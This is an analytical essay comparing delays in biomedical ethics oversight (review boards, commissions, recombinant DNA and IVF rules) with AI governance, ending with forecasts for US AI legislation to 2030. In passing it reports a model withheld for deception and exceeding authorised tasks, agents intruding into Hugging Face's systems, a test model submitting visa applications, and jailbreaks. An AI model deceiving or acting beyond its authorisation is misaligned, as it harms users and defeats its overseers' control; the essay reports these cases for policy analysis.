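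The actual wait will be longer. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills unless Congress passes them within weeks. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump, who wants AI companies to regulate themselves, can veto what it passes. If he signed SAFE AI on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office.

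## Evidence on whether the institutions changed anything

An AI law that takes effect in 2029 will matter only if it leads developers to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Biomedicine offers limited guidance on this. American researchers have needed committee approval for federally funded work on people since 1966, but most of the evidence is about how review boards operate, and very little is about whether they make anyone safer.

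### What researchers have measured about review boards

In 2011 Abbott and Grady systematically reviewed research on American review boards. They found 43 studies, on topics such as how boards work and how much they differ, and concluded that important gaps in knowledge remained. Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 papers, 147 of which assessed administrative processes. Only seven studied research participants, whom the boards exist to protect.

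*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 20 boards at ten large medical institutions conduct 104 reviews of proposed projects. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. In half of the reviews, they never compared the project's risks with its benefits. When projects carried more than minimal risk, the boards didn't address ways to reduce it in 21 percent of reviews. Members may have settled some of these points before the meeting, but the boards evidently spent more effort on the consent form than on the project's risks.

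Government inspectors don't measure protection either. They check whether a board follows the regulations. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found about 2,300 boards in the United States. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. The health department's own office averaged seven a year, less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees. Inspectors choose boards partly by how many projects each one reports, and some of those figures are wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, so its projects were counted eight times.

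In 2009 GAO investigators ran a more direct test. They invented a medical device and contacted three independent boards, which aren't part of any institution that does research. One of them approved the fictitious study. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but this is one of the few tests where everyone can agree on the right answer. Independent boards' share of the drug research in FDA records has since grown, from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. An FDA assessment in 2024 found that these boards made up less than 5 percent of those the agency had selected for inspection.

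Federal reviewers have been asking for a measure of boards' effectiveness since 1998. After GAO repeated the request, health officials held expert meetings in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because officials had discussed the options. *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*, a 2025 review, found that there were still no established measures. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* describes a method that scores committees on their membership, resources, procedures, transparency and self-monitoring, so a committee could do well on all five and still approve a dangerous trial.

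### Different answers to the same application

Even if nobody can say which decisions are right, researchers can check whether committees agree. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 British committees whose members didn't know that others had it too. The proposed trial would compare continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with stopping them, both of which are common practice. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

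Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, all three because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Either those three were right and the other nine failed to protect the families, or they were wrong and blocked a useful trial of two treatments that babies were already getting. The outcome depended on which committee received the application. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited agreed to take part, so those tested may not have been typical.

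The authority that coordinates England's research ethics committees runs similar exercises itself. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) explain in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* that it has several of its 67 committees review the same project, and analysts compare the minutes. The comparison can reveal inconsistency, but committees that agree may all be making the same mistake.

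### Delay and its cost in lives

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a single study of brain injuries through approval at 66 centres in 18 countries. No board rejected it. Approval took between one and 535 days, with a median of 114. Boards asked about matters such as consent, scans, blood samples and privacy, so the wait may have brought some improvements. But protecting patients in one country can hardly have required hundreds of days more review than in another.

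The best-supported complaint about burden is that several boards review the same study. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, found that review was likely to be burdensome only in this case. Since 2020, American rules have required a single board for most federally funded studies at more than one institution. The European results suggest that a central board saves time only if it replaces the local ones. The median time was 98 days where a central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where each centre also needed a full local review. Purely local review was faster than either, at 50 days, but it was mostly used in different countries.

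Simon Whitney, an American doctor and lawyer, thinks the worst cost of delay is that "patients die while better treatments are still in development", as Whitney wrote in a medical journal. He and the law professor Carl Schneider tried to count the deaths, using a 1980s trial called ISIS-2 that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on heart attack patients. British doctors could enrol patients after a brief mention of research, while American patients had to sign a long consent form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. If American doctors had recruited as fast as the British, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out the calculation:

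19,633 eligible US patients a month × 8 months × 5.6% fewer deaths × 75% of patients treated ≈ 6,500 lives.

Hunter makes three objections. First, the delay came from the consent requirement, and researchers ought to ask for proper consent whether or not a board makes them. Second, ISIS-2 was an unusual success, and delaying a trial of a treatment that doesn't work causes no deaths. Third, researchers do other work while they wait for approval, so total research hardly falls.

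The first two objections are strong. The figure of 6,500 includes no time spent waiting for a board's decision, so it can't measure the effect of that wait. The third is weaker, because researchers can finish as many studies each year and still deliver each successful treatment a few months later. Patients who die during those months are harmed by the delay. A fairer estimate would count only the wait for approval and average it over failed trials as well as successful ones.

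### Why nobody has a clean comparison

Researchers would struggle to test whether review boards prevent injuries by randomly assigning some projects to review and letting others go ahead without it. Federal rules forbid this for most of the relevant research, and few people would volunteer for the unreviewed projects. The trial would also have to be very large, because serious avoidable injuries are rare. If one unreviewed project in 1,000 caused such an injury and review halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. According to GAO, just over 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting in the United States in October 2022.

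Comparing research before and after 1966 doesn't show what the new rule changed, because nobody had kept a reliable count of earlier injuries and the rule came at the same time as scandals and changing attitudes to consent. Research that escapes review today is also a poor comparison group, because it differs from reviewed research in funding, subject and risk. Even when a reviewed trial is safe, the reason may be the review board, the company paying for the trial or a careful doctor.

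A board's best effect may also leave no record, because researchers who expect a review may never propose their most dangerous ideas. But a review doesn't guarantee protection, since the panel that reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969 let it continue.

Hunter adds that when only one country's committee objects to an international study, it may have been overzealous or the only one to notice a risk. More data wouldn't settle that disagreement if people accept the same facts but differ about what researchers owe their subjects. The lack of proof that boards work is therefore weak evidence that they are useless, but it means no one can cite their record as proof that a similar board would make AI safer.

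### Which commissions changed the rules

Advisory commissions are easier to assess, because a reader can compare their recommendations with later laws. Brian and Cook-Deegan rate the National Commission of 1974 highly because its reports led to federal regulations. They credit it with the American combination of independent review and informed consent. That is too much credit, because the government already required committee review before the commission existed. The commission had a more distinctive influence on later rules, such as the special protections for prisoners in 1978 and children in 1983.

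The evidence is clearer that the President's Commission influenced the law on brain death, since states modelled their statutes on its 1981 report. It had less success with *Securing Access to Health Care* (1983), one of its most difficult reports. Some commissioners dissented, and Americans were still divided over the subject more than thirty years later.

The two most recent commissions, under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, put public deliberation ahead of changing policy. Brian and Cook-Deegan defend this, arguing that a commission can educate the public, clarify a disagreement or give politicians time to think. A commission can also help a president who rejects its advice. President Clinton looked more cautious than his advisers when he rejected the NIH embryo panel's most controversial proposal within hours of its 1994 report, though he accepted many of its other recommendations.

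These uses are real, but if an ignored report can count as a success, it is hard to see what would count as a failure. Brian and Cook-Deegan acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria. The commissions that succeeded by the narrower test of changing the rules each had an advantage. The health secretary had to respond to the National Commission's recommendations, and the President's Commission gave legislators a statute they could copy. An AI commission with neither advantage would probably have less effect on the law, however good its reports.

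### Codes, impact statements and Stanford's review

Researchers can test an ethics code with a controlled experiment, because withholding the code from a control group harms nobody. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told one group to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, and found no effect on its decisions compared with a control group. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* treats this as a warning for AI guidelines, and suggests that one reason for such results is that general principles are hard to apply to design work.

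An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect. It also used hypothetical decisions, with no colleagues to consult and no penalty for ignoring the code. It is better evidence against publishing principles without enforcing them than against a code that an employer enforces.

The impact statements that the NeurIPS conference required in 2020 are harder to judge. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all of that year's roughly 1,900 papers and examined how far researchers discussed harms as well as benefits. They concluded that organisers needed to give researchers better incentives and clearer guidance. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample in more detail, including how specific and how certain the statements were.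 Both studies show what researchers were willing to write, but they cannot show that a statement changed the research it described, because that research was already finished.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes early enough to affect research projects. In *Ethics and society review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the review in its first year. All of those surveyed were willing to go through it again, and 58 percent felt it had influenced their project's design. The survey was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is 37 to 77 percent.

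That 58 percent is a share of researchers, not of projects that the evaluators saw change. The people surveyed had reason to be polite about a process that controlled their grants, and there was no comparison group. Even so, the results are more encouraging than those for the computing code, probably because researchers had to discuss a particular project with someone before receiving the money.

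Ordinary university committees may do some of the same work. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, analysed AI-related ethics applications at one university and concluded that existing committees can help researchers consider the ethical issues. But applications show only what researchers planned. After approval, most committees rely on the researchers' own periodic reports and participants' complaints, so they may not hear about a project that departs from its plan.

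### Whether AI companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of them scored zero. Because the scores depend on public disclosures, a company that kept good security measures secret would get no credit for them.

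Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure how demanding the written frameworks are, not whether companies follow them.

Outsiders find compliance hard to judge partly because the company that writes a framework also interprets it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. Under California's new law, a company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty.

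At least once, a company has stopped a release because of its own tests. In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

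OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is better evidence than a published promise, because the tests changed what the company did. But the safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders can't tell from one model held back how many others should have been. Medical review boards have the same problem, but the people who approve a trial aren't supposed to be the ones running it.

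### Symbolic rules and excessive ones

Critics worry that an ethics institution set up quickly will be symbolic, letting people point to it and carry on as before. They also worry that an institution with real power will overreach and block valuable work. In 2007, for example, federal officials halted research on a checklist for preventing infections in intensive care because they said it needed review as human research. They allowed it to resume the next year.

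An ethics board can delay research for a long time and still give patients little protection. The boards that Lidz and colleagues observed, for example, were demanding about consent forms but often did not discuss risk. Giving such a board more power would lengthen the delays without necessarily making anyone safer.

NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which it began to relax in January 1979, seem to support both the critics who think the rules were symbolic and those who think they were excessive. The first group can point out that the rules had helped scientists show they could regulate themselves, and that NIH loosened them once Congress had lost interest in passing a law. The feared epidemics never came, so the second group can argue that laboratories had spent time and money on precautions against a danger that didn't exist.

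The rules changed what scientists did. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco copied a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The next year a Harvard team travelled to a military laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene, because the experiment needed the strictest level of containment.

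The criticism that the rules were too strict is harder to answer. The lack of accidents before 1979 proves little, since either the precautions or the harmlessness of the bacteria could explain it. After 1979, many more laboratories did these experiments with lighter precautions, and no known epidemic followed. This suggests that the original rules were probably stricter than necessary for the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Scientists could not have known this in 1976, and NIH could correct the mistake fairly easily by revising its guidelines.

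## The delays compared, and what they predict for AI

NIH's recombinant DNA rules were probably too strict, but they were early. The first version became binding on federally supported laboratories 20 months after Herbert Boyer described his plasmids. Britain took more than twelve years to pass its IVF law, and the United States still has no law licensing IVF clinics.

Both delays in the table end when the first binding rule became law or a condition of funding, even if the duties it imposed began later. A commission's published advice counts as a guideline.

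| Case | Capability date | First guideline | First commission or standing body | First binding rule | Likely trigger of the rule | Capability delay | Trigger delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on patients, US | none | August 1947 | November 1953 | October 1962 (drug trials) | thalidomide story, July 1962 | none | under 3 months |
| Dialysis, US | 1960 | none | by 1962 | none on choosing patients | none | no end | none |
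| Heart transplants and brain death, US | December 1967 | August 1968 | 1968 | 1970 (Kansas) | first transplant | over 2 years | over 2 years |
| Recombinant DNA, US | June 1973 | July 1974 | October 1974 | February 1975 (federal money) | Boyer's talk | 20 months | 20 months |
| IVF, US | July 1978 | May 1979 | 1978 | none on licensing clinics | none | no end | none |
| IVF, Victoria | July 1978 | September 1982 | 1982 | November 1984 | orphaned embryos, 1984 | 6 years 4 months | months |
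| IVF, Britain | July 1978 | July 1984 | July 1982 | November 1990 | no single event | 12 years 3 months | unclear |
| IVF, Germany | July 1978 | 1985 | 1984 | December 1990 | no single event | 12 years 5 months | unclear |
| Genetic testing, US | 1986 | 1993 | October 1990 | August 1996 (group health plans) | no single event | about 10 years | unclear |
| Gene therapy, US | September 1990 | November 1982 | October 1974 | by 1980 (federal money) | none | 10 years before | none |
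| Cloning, US | February 1997 | June 1997 | October 1995 | March 1997 (federal money) | news of Dolly | under 2 weeks | under 2 weeks |
| Gain-of-function research, US | 2011 | January 2012 | none new | March 2012 (federal money) | bird flu announcement | months | months |
| Embryo editing, US | June 2012 | March 2015 | none new | December 2015 | edited embryos, April 2015 | 3½ years | 8 months |
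| Embryo editing, China | June 2012 | 2003 | none new | March 2021 | He Jiankui, November 2018 | almost 9 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Mirror life, US | not yet | 1992 | none | July 2026 (federal money) | warning, December 2024 | before the capability | 19 months |

Many of the quick rules cover only people who take federal money. If we count only national laws, plus Victoria's, that apply no matter who pays for the work, ten cases remain among existing technologies. Six ended in a law, after a median of just over nine years. The other four are federal laws that the United States never passed, on recombinant DNA, IVF clinics, cloning and gain-of-function research. Each of the four has gone unpassed for about fifteen years or more, longer than the slowest of the six laws took, so we can rank them last without knowing whether or when they will pass. The median for all ten is 12 years and 4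 months.

Ten cases is a small sample, and they aren't independent, since four concern IVF in different places and six come from the United States. But the United States is also the country whose AI law is hardest to predict. Congress passed a general law on two of the six American technologies, and one of those laws, on embryo editing, is a clause that Congress has to renew with every budget.

Where the trigger is clear, the wait for a response was never much more than two years, but that figure leaves out every trigger that led to nothing. Congress passed statutes after thalidomide, Tuskegee and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, all of which involved visible damage. It passed none on the matter in question after Christiaan Barnard's transplant, Boyer's plasmids, Louise Brown's birth or Dolly, which were surprises without victims. Embryo editing is again the exception, because Congress acted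 before anyone had been harmed.

### AI from three starting dates

AI ethics institutions can look late, quick or early depending on when the capability is said to have arrived. A suitable starting date for rules on software that classifies people is September 2012, when AlexNet succeeded at labelling photographs. For rules on general-purpose models, it is November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. For rules on agents that act outside their makers' control, the best date so far is July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

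| Institution | From AlexNet | From ChatGPT | From the July 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI principles, January 2017 | 4 years 3 months | almost 6 years before | 9½ years before |
| Companies' promises to the White House, July 2023 | 10 years 10 months | about 8 months | 3 years before |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 11 years 2 months | 11 months | 2 years 8 months before |
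| EU AI Act, August 2024 | 11 years 10 months | 20 months | almost 2 years before |
| California's frontier law, signed September 2025 | 13 years | 2 years 10 months | about 10 months before |
| US federal law on frontier models | 14 years, no end | 4 years, no end | 5 months, no end |

Measured from AlexNet, the EU AI Act took nearly as long as Britain's IVF law, so AI ethics institutions are about as slow as the slower biomedical ones. AI looks worse on guidelines. Biologists called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments 13 months after Boyer's talk, whereas AI researchers took over four years to agree on principles, which didn't halt any research.

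Measured from ChatGPT's release, the response to AI was quick. The first promises came as quickly as Harvard's definition of brain death, and Britain's AI institute opened sooner than NIH's recombinant DNA committee did. Europe and California both passed AI laws faster than any of the six biomedical laws were passed, although Argentina's decree against cloning was faster still and came in twelve days.

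Measured from July 2026, nearly all the AI institutions were early, as they were for gene therapy. But early institutions are useful only if they fit the problem when it comes. NIH's committee had spent years on the questions a gene therapy trial would raise. California's law, which requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, was in force when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

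Guidelines and advisory bodies for AI alignment are arriving sooner than their biomedical counterparts did. Alignment has no such lead in federal statutes, because Congress had also passed none four years after Boyer's talk, Louise Brown's birth or Dolly.

### Other attempts to measure the lag

Long waits followed by quick responses have also occurred outside biomedicine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but Congress didn't regulate aviation until 1926. Britain had rules by 1920 and the Soviet Union by 1921. In the mid-1960s, hobbyists learned to make free telephone calls by imitating the network's control tones. Congress passed its main law on computer crime about two decades later.

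High-speed computer trading shows both delays. It became possible in 1998 and went largely unregulated for twelve years. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour in the "flash crash". On 10 June, 35 days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for pausing trade in individual shares. It could move that fast because it already had authority over stock exchanges.

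Failure First, an independent project concerned mainly with AI in robots and vehicles, has tried to measure the lag for AI directly. Version 0.1 of its Governance Lag Index covers 90 failures and weaknesses in AI systems, from 2013 to early 2026. The project looks for four dates in each case: when someone first documented the problem publicly, when a non-binding framework acknowledged it, when a binding law covered it, and when an authority became able to enforce that law. The lag is the time from the first date to the last.

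Only nine of the 90 cases have all the dates needed, and their median lag is 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. The shortest lag is 65 days, from a near miss between a Waymo self-driving car and a school bus to a recall by the road safety regulator. The longest is 3,008 days, for racial bias in COMPAS, which the project treats as enforceable from 2024. Congress never passed a law in response to COMPAS, so that date probably refers to the EU AI Act, which doesn't govern American courts.

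The median is not very informative because it leaves out the 81 censored cases, which have no end date yet. Suppose researchers follow ten AI failures. Two led to an enforceable rule, one after two years and the other after six, so the median delay is four years. That figure leaves out four failures that have gone seven years without a rule and four that came to light only a year ago.

A better method, which medical statisticians use for survival times, asks at each point what share of the cases still under observation comes to an end. At two years, six of the ten cases are old enough to count, and one of them ends. At six years, one of the remaining five ends. The share still without a rule is

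5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3.

Two-thirds of the failures are therefore still open after six years, and the true median is more than seven years. Failure First could do the same calculation from the start dates of its 81 open cases. Until then, its figure of 2,032 days is based on nine cases, four of which involve autonomous vehicles.

The project's comparison with other industries has a different flaw. It gives usual response times of 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft, 24 to 48 for a new reactor design and 36 to 84 for a new class of drug, and compares these with about 67 months for AI. But the aircraft figure is how long a regulator takes to approve one product under existing rules, while the AI figure is how long governments took to make the rules and find someone to enforce them. The matching figure for aviation is the 23 years before 1926, which would make AI the faster of the two.

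An airline was selling tickets in Florida in 1914, before the United States had aviation regulators. Failure First explains the difference by saying that regulators existed before commercial aviation, which is wrong for the United States. Its broader point about readiness is sound, and the 65-day recall supports it.

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a 2025 study, reports that only 4.23 percent of American AI bills reached any final outcome. This is weak evidence of neglect, because only a few percent of bills on any subject become law in a typical Congress. State legislatures did a little better, enacting 14 of the 191 AI bills introduced in 2023, or 7 percent, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills that year, up from 88 the year before.

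The rate for a single bill is also a poor guide to whether Congress will pass some AI law. If three bills each had a 4.23 percent chance and their fates were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − (1 − 0.0423)³ ≈ 12 percent.

With a hundred such bills it would be nearly 99 percent. Neither number is a good forecast, because the bills compete for the same few days of debate and face the same president. The study also found that bills with more sponsors made less progress. Perhaps members are most willing to sponsor a bill when they want to show concern about an issue but don't expect the bill to pass.

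### Adjusting for pace and reach

A delay of one year means more if the technology changes faster during it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, merges many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would start 18 months after the bill passed, and during that time the frontier would gain

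14 × 1.5 = 21 points.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024 and its o3 about 147 the following April, so 21 points is roughly twice that gain. The real figure could be higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored a record 174. That is 27 points above o3, which was released less than nineteen months earlier.

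A government that responded as quickly as Britain did in 2023 would now fall nearly twice as far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, with a lot of uncertainty about the earliest models. Britain opened its institute eleven months after ChatGPT came out, and the frontier moved about 7 points in that time. At the current 14 points a year, it would move about 13 points in eleven months.

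This supports the version of the pacing problem that measures delays by how much the technology changed rather than by years, but only within AI. Nobody has a similar index for IVF or gene splicing, so we can't say whether AI changed more during its delays than they did during theirs. The index also doesn't measure danger, since a model could gain 21 points in mathematics and physics without becoming any harder to control.

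The number of people each technology had reached when an institution formed around it is easier to compare. Seattle's committee was choosing patients for 17 dialysis places. IVF had produced at most a couple of children when the American Ethics Advisory Board began work in 1978, and recombinant DNA had no patients when NIH set up its committee. In November 2023, within days of the launch of Britain's AI institute, Sam Altman said 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

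AI's first government safety body took only eleven months to form, but it was very late when measured by how many people were already using the technology. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since most ChatGPT users wanted help with something like an email, while a kidney patient turned away in Seattle would die. But the number of users matters for Collingridge's dilemma, because many of them will object if a regulator wants to change the product.

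### How far the analogy holds

Nearly all the fast American rules on biotechnology worked through grants. AI companies pay for their own models, so the government would have to rely on its purchasing, controls over computer chips, or agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The fastest federal rule on a new biotechnology that didn't work through funding took three and a half years.

Commercial stakes also suggest that the response to AI will be slower. Biologists had no products to lose in 1974, whereas by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Insurers and employers had much less at stake in genetic discrimination, yet they held up a bill that the Senate had twice passed unanimously. That delay is also a reason not to read too much into opinion polls such as the Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in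 Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

Very few companies can train a frontier model, which ought to make agreement easier than it was among the laboratories of the 1970s. Open-weight models reduce this advantage because they spread the same abilities much more widely. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one such model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

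Vermeer thinks controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI if dangerous systems need expensive hardware that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI is widely accessible, he considers genetic engineering the better model. The hardware is still concentrated. According to Epoch AI's figures, 72 percent of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

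Rivalry between states hardly affected the biomedical cases, so nuclear weapons are a better guide to its effects. The United States used the first atomic bombs in August 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed after 12 years, in 1957, and the non-proliferation treaty after 23, in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and that the later treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

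Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has countless civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz replies that comparing the two can still be useful where they differ, for instance by showing that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. The nuclear record also suggests that rivalry slows treaties more than domestic law. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. But the government already owned the technology, which made this much easier than regulating Google or OpenAI would be.

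CSIS describes an American administration focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it considers burdensome. The states have nevertheless continued to legislate on AI.

For a forecast, the most important difference between AI and the earlier cases may be AI's lack of visible victims. The incidents of 2026 harmed companies and embarrassed AI developers, but they had no victims comparable to the men of Tuskegee or the children affected by thalidomide. Campaigners are still using them to press for regulation. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response, and asked for mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits.

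Surprise has led at least one legislator to support an AI bill. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Lori Trahan attributed her support for the Great American AI Act to the announcement of Mythos and its hacking skills. Surprise also led legislators to introduce bills after Dolly and Boyer's plasmids, but none passed.

### What forecasters have got wrong

A forecast about AI law depends partly on how fast AI will progress, which most people have underestimated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

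The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. But Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so faster technical progress doesn't bring every consequence forward equally.

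Forecasts about legislation seem to err in the opposite direction. On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. According to Stan, the draft being negotiated that month would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies. Six days after Gold's report, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". By early December the draft was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues compared.

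One bill is weak evidence, but official deadlines have also slipped. Europe's standards for high-risk AI and the White House's policy on gain-of-function research were both late. It seems sensible to expect AI capabilities to arrive somewhat earlier than the median forecast, and institutions somewhat later than their sponsors announce.

The two errors could combine badly. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, imagined AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act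 in the middle of 2027, most of its rules would start around January 2029, during that period.

### Predictions up to 2030

The percentages below are judgements based on a small number of cases, so a difference of ten points between two of them means little.

| Prediction | Chance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The White House task force publishes a plan by 12 February 2027 | 60% | silence, or an extension |
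| It imposes no duty backed by a penalty by that date | 95% | compulsory testing or reporting, with fines |
| Congress passes no law on frontier models before 3 January 2027 | 98% | a clause in a year-end spending bill |
| Congress passes a binding one by the end of 2027 | 20% | a signing in the first half of 2027 would suggest this is too low |
| Congress passes a binding one by 3 January 2029 | 40% | bills that never leave committee in 2027 would suggest this is too high |
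| If it does, the law mainly requires safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | 80% | legal limits on how fast models may improve |
| At least two more states pass frontier laws by the end of 2027 | 75% | a federal law that overrides them |
| The task force no longer exists in January 2030 | 85% | a statute that makes it permanent |
| The United States and China sign no binding treaty on frontier AI before 2030 | 93% | formal negotiations on inspection by 2028 |

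The two good precedents for the task force's 120-day deadline suggest different delays. President Clinton gave his bioethics commission 90 days to report on cloning, and it took 105. In 2025 President Trump also allowed 120 days for a new policy on gain-of-function research, and the policy arrived more than ten months late. The task force cannot penalise anyone itself, so a binding rule would have to come from an agency that can.

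We will learn more from the plan's details than from its publication. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is designing the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The first incident the task force dealt with was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A useful reporting system would set a deadline in hours, as New York's law does, and specify what happens to a company that misses it.

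The science advisers' report should also be public by then. It is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the last of which matters most for alignment. Readers will also be able to check whether the companies have named their outside auditors and whether anyone outside the companies can read the auditors' findings. But the strongest sign of change would be if the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, asked for a statute.

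The general record supports a low estimate for Congress, which passed only two federal laws for six biotechnologies, neither within three years. Other facts justify a higher estimate. The bills are already written, which helped in 1962 and 1974, and AI was a major issue in the November elections. However, Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Hashim and colleagues also point out that only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, because Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft in December, and one of its sponsors, Don Beyer, was asking experts for comments, according to an announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

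If the July 2026 disclosures turn out to be a trigger like Tuskegee, a federal law should follow by about July 2028, but if they are more like Dolly, there may never be one. The forty percent probability of a law by January 2029 is a compromise between these two readings.

A first law will probably require what companies already do. The National Research Act of 1974 did this with review boards, and California did it with safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting officials limit the pace of development. No biomedical statute in the table gave a regulator that kind of power over a whole industry.

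The prediction about the states is based on only a few successes. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws within three months of each other in 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier bill had passed in Illinois by June 2026. New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's, and having a text to copy also helped the states agree on a definition of death. A federal override used to be the main threat to state laws, but none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger ones.

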